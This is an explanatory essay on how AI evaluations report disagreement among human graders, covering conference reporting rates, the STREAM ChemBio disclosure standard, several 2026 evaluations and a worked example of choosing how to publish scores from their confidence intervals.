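Sometimes the disagreement between human graders is the main result. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label what became of research questions in astronomy, including whether later work had "substantially resolved" them. A non-expert and a professional annotation team gave the same label only 41% to 44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, with a kappa of 0.60. Without the human labels, the scheme would have looked fairly reliable. The paper concludes that its categories are too loosely defined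 for anyone to apply consistently.

Detailed grades also let outsiders find mistakes. For example, Mohsin's published averages for each annotator suggest that the annotators graded whole reports rather than single answers. The three averages that Yu and colleagues published for SKILL-MIX don't allow this check.

Publishing every individual grade has drawbacks. Readers can quote whichever rater they agree with, and colleagues may recognise the members of a small expert panel. Most readers also won't analyse a spreadsheet, so they still need a summary with an interval that reflects the full uncertainty. Individual grades work better as a supplement to that summary than as a replacement.

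### What conference papers report

Most papers report too little for readers to account for the noise in human scores. Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, of which 1,891 appeared to study long texts and use human evaluation. The team checked by hand which of 20 criteria were reported in 284 papers from 2024 and 2025.

| What the paper reports | Share of the 284 papers |
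|---|---|
| Number of items graded | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for the raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | About 10% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, although Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to meet about 15 or 16. They scored leniently, counting even inadequate information on a criterion. Some of the 54% that reported no agreement figure had a single rater or settled disagreements by discussion. Others may have measured agreement and left it out because it was low, but this count can't show how many.

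Careful reporting is hard even for specialists. Mei and colleagues say in their methods section that their own coders agreed on 81% of yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. But in the sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template, they give 73% and 0.54 for the same coding. Both sets of figures are based on only five papers.

The decline in human evaluation isn't limited to one conference. Across all of them, the share of long-text papers with human evaluation was 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of such papers still nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but research on long texts grew faster. (Language models selected these papers, and about a fifth of those that people checked didn't belong, so the counts are approximate.)

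Half of the hand-coded papers used automated graders, and a fifth of those used them to grade some qualities that no person graded. Mei and colleagues found that reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human grades to check an automated grader. They argue that such papers should meet higher standards, because errors in the human grades carry over into every later judgment about the grader.

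### What STREAM asks for

In AI safety, a set of reporting rules covers human grading directly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a full-credit level, and several concern grading:

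| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded | Qualifications and institutions | Number of raters and how the company recruited them |
| How they graded | The instructions, and whether grading was blind | Raters per item and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between raters | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic fits |
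| Check on an automated grader | Whether the company compared it with experts, another automated grader or nothing | An agreement statistic, and whether the check covered all items or a subset |

A company with low agreement among its graders can therefore earn full credit only if it reports this. It should also point out any disagreement that affects the conclusion about what the model can do. The rules cover only how well an evaluation is reported, so a badly designed one can comply with all of them.

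In a sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a model, raters discuss their disagreements and drop the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. If the other 93% averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average for all responses could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.63. A company that drops responses should report that range.

The criterion for automated graders also doesn't strictly require companies to report how many items were checked. The sample answer does report that three microbiologists graded 192 of 1,920 responses, and that their grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones. With a sample that size, the true correlation is probably between 0.74 and 0.85. If they had graded only 20 responses, the true correlation could be between 0.55 and 0.92, and a company could still earn the same credit.

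*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria fully or partly, but individual evaluations did much worse. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a long-answer test on biological risk. Gemini's best evaluation met 5 of 19.

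None of the reports said concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions. This makes selective reporting harder to detect, because a company that hasn't done so can explain away any unfavorable grade. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed, so the figures are weak evidence about current or typical reports.

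### How evaluations in 2026 handled noisy grades

Like *Skill-Mix*, *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) relied on automated grades after finding that people disagreed. It graded conversations that tested conflict resolution and project management. About half the conversations had a grade from one expert, and about a quarter had grades from two. After several rounds of practice, kappa between the experts was still only 0.45 to 0.64. The automated grader agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so the rest of the paper uses only automated grades. It adds that the results with human ratings are "qualitatively similar".

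That is more open than saying nothing, because readers learn how far the experts agreed. But "qualitatively similar" results could have the same ranking with gaps half the size. The researchers had human grades for half the conversations, so they could have published both sets of results or used the human grades to correct the automated ones.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) published much noisier scores. Two experts graded analyses that AI agents produced with and without an added set of instructions. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was −0.15 for a single rating. Their grades for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point advantage of the agents with added instructions. The paper treats its findings as descriptive and exploratory.

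That label is right for a small sample, but comparing 0.67 with 0.39 doesn't prove it, because 0.67 describes single grades and 0.39 is a difference between averages. If the disagreements were random and each version had 50 analyses, they would give the difference a standard error of only about 0.08, and a gap of 0.39 would be convincing.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports each criterion according to the level of agreement on its grades, which keeps reliable scores from lending credibility to unreliable ones. Three annotators regraded 100 pairs of outputs without knowing which condition each output came from. Where agreement was high, as on expert depth and following procedures, the paper treats the automated scores as quantitative. Agreement was moderate on not making things up, so the paper treats those scores only as a sign of direction. For two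 criteria with low agreement, it describes the outputs in words.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) treats two sets of expert grades differently. For one exercise, it gives a rule for interpreting 0-to-4 ratings from more than a dozen experts. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal that the model helps with known weapons, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three) would be a signal that it helps with new ones. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4, which the median alone would not show.

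In the other test, ten biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological agent with the model's help, and several outside experts graded the plans. The card reports that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, but it gives no scores and no measure of agreement. STREAM doesn't cover this type of trial, and ten plans are too few for a stable agreement coefficient. But a few sentences on where the experts disagreed would have shown whether the verdict was unanimous or narrow.

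Large evaluations can publish human scores even when agreement between graders is modest. Patwardhan and colleagues made human comparisons the main result of GDPval and offered their automated grader only as an experimental extra.

### Letting the claim decide

Researchers can avoid much of this dilemma by asking what the grades are precise enough to show. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before grading starts, write down the claim and the smallest margin that matters, such as a lead of 0.05.
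2. Work out the interval that the claim needs. Its half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end, should be no larger than that margin.
3. Calculate the interval that the human grades give, including differences between raters.
4. Publish the grades in the strongest form that their interval supports.

For the third step, there is a simple method if each of K raters grades a separate random set of prompts. The researchers average each rater's grades and treat the K averages as their data:

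half-width of the 95% interval = t × standard deviation of the raters' averages ÷ √K

For a 95% confidence interval, the multiplier t is 4.3 with three raters, 2.8 with five and 2.4 with eight. To compare two systems, researchers calculate the interval from each rater's average difference between the systems' scores.

| What the human grades can show | Publish as |
|---|---|
| How good a system is, closely enough for the claim | A score with its interval |
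| Which system is better, but not how good either one is | A comparison only |
| How often the automated grader is wrong, but not which system is better | A check on the automated grader |
| None of these | A described pilot |

A descriptive report of a pilot study states who graded, how many items there were, how far apart the grades were and what the raters disagreed about, without ranking the systems. In every case, the individual grades belong in an appendix if the raters' privacy allows it.

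Researchers decide how to publish the scores based on the width of the interval, which doesn't depend on which system won. If the interval is narrow enough for a comparison, they publish the comparison even if it shows no difference or contradicts their automated grader. This addresses the concern behind withholding, because a noisy average is never presented as the main result, and it prevents researchers from dropping unwelcome results.

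### An invented evaluation

A charity that advises tenants wants to replace its old chatbot with a new version. Eight housing advisers each grade both versions' answers to 60 different prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The charity hopes to claim that the new version meets its standard of 0.65 and that it is better than the old one. It expects the new version to score about 0.70, so the first claim needs a half-width of at most 0.05. An improvement of 0.05 would justify the switch, so the second claim needs the same half-width.

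| Adviser | Old version | New version | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.66 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.68 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.71 | +0.13 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.58 | +0.09 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| Mean | 0.605 | 0.675 | +0.07 |

The new version's average is 0.675, with a half-width of 0.063. That is too wide to support the claim that it meets the standard of 0.65, which also falls inside the interval from 0.61 to 0.74. The improvement is 0.07, with a half-width of 0.048, which is just narrow enough to report. The charity should therefore publish that advisers graded the new version 0.07 higher, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12, but it shouldn't announce that the new version meets the standard.

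Suppose an automated grader scores the same answers and puts the old version ahead by 0.02. That difference is outside the human interval, so the charity should report the conflict and stop using the automated grader to compare these versions until it knows the cause. With chatbots A and B, the human interval was wide enough that either chatbot could have been ahead, so the same kind of conflict did not show whether the automated grader was wrong.

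If the charity had hired only the first three advisers, the improvement would have been 0.09 with a half-width of 0.16, too wide for a comparison. Their grades could still be useful for a narrower question. Suppose the rubric also covers whether an answer gives the correct deadline for replying to an eviction notice. The advisers look up the deadline for 200 answers that the automated grader passed on this point and find two mistakes. The grader's error rate among such answers is probably no more than about 3%. If the charity had decided beforehand to accept up to 5%, it could publish this as a check on the automated grader for deadlines and describe the grades for overall quality as a pilot.
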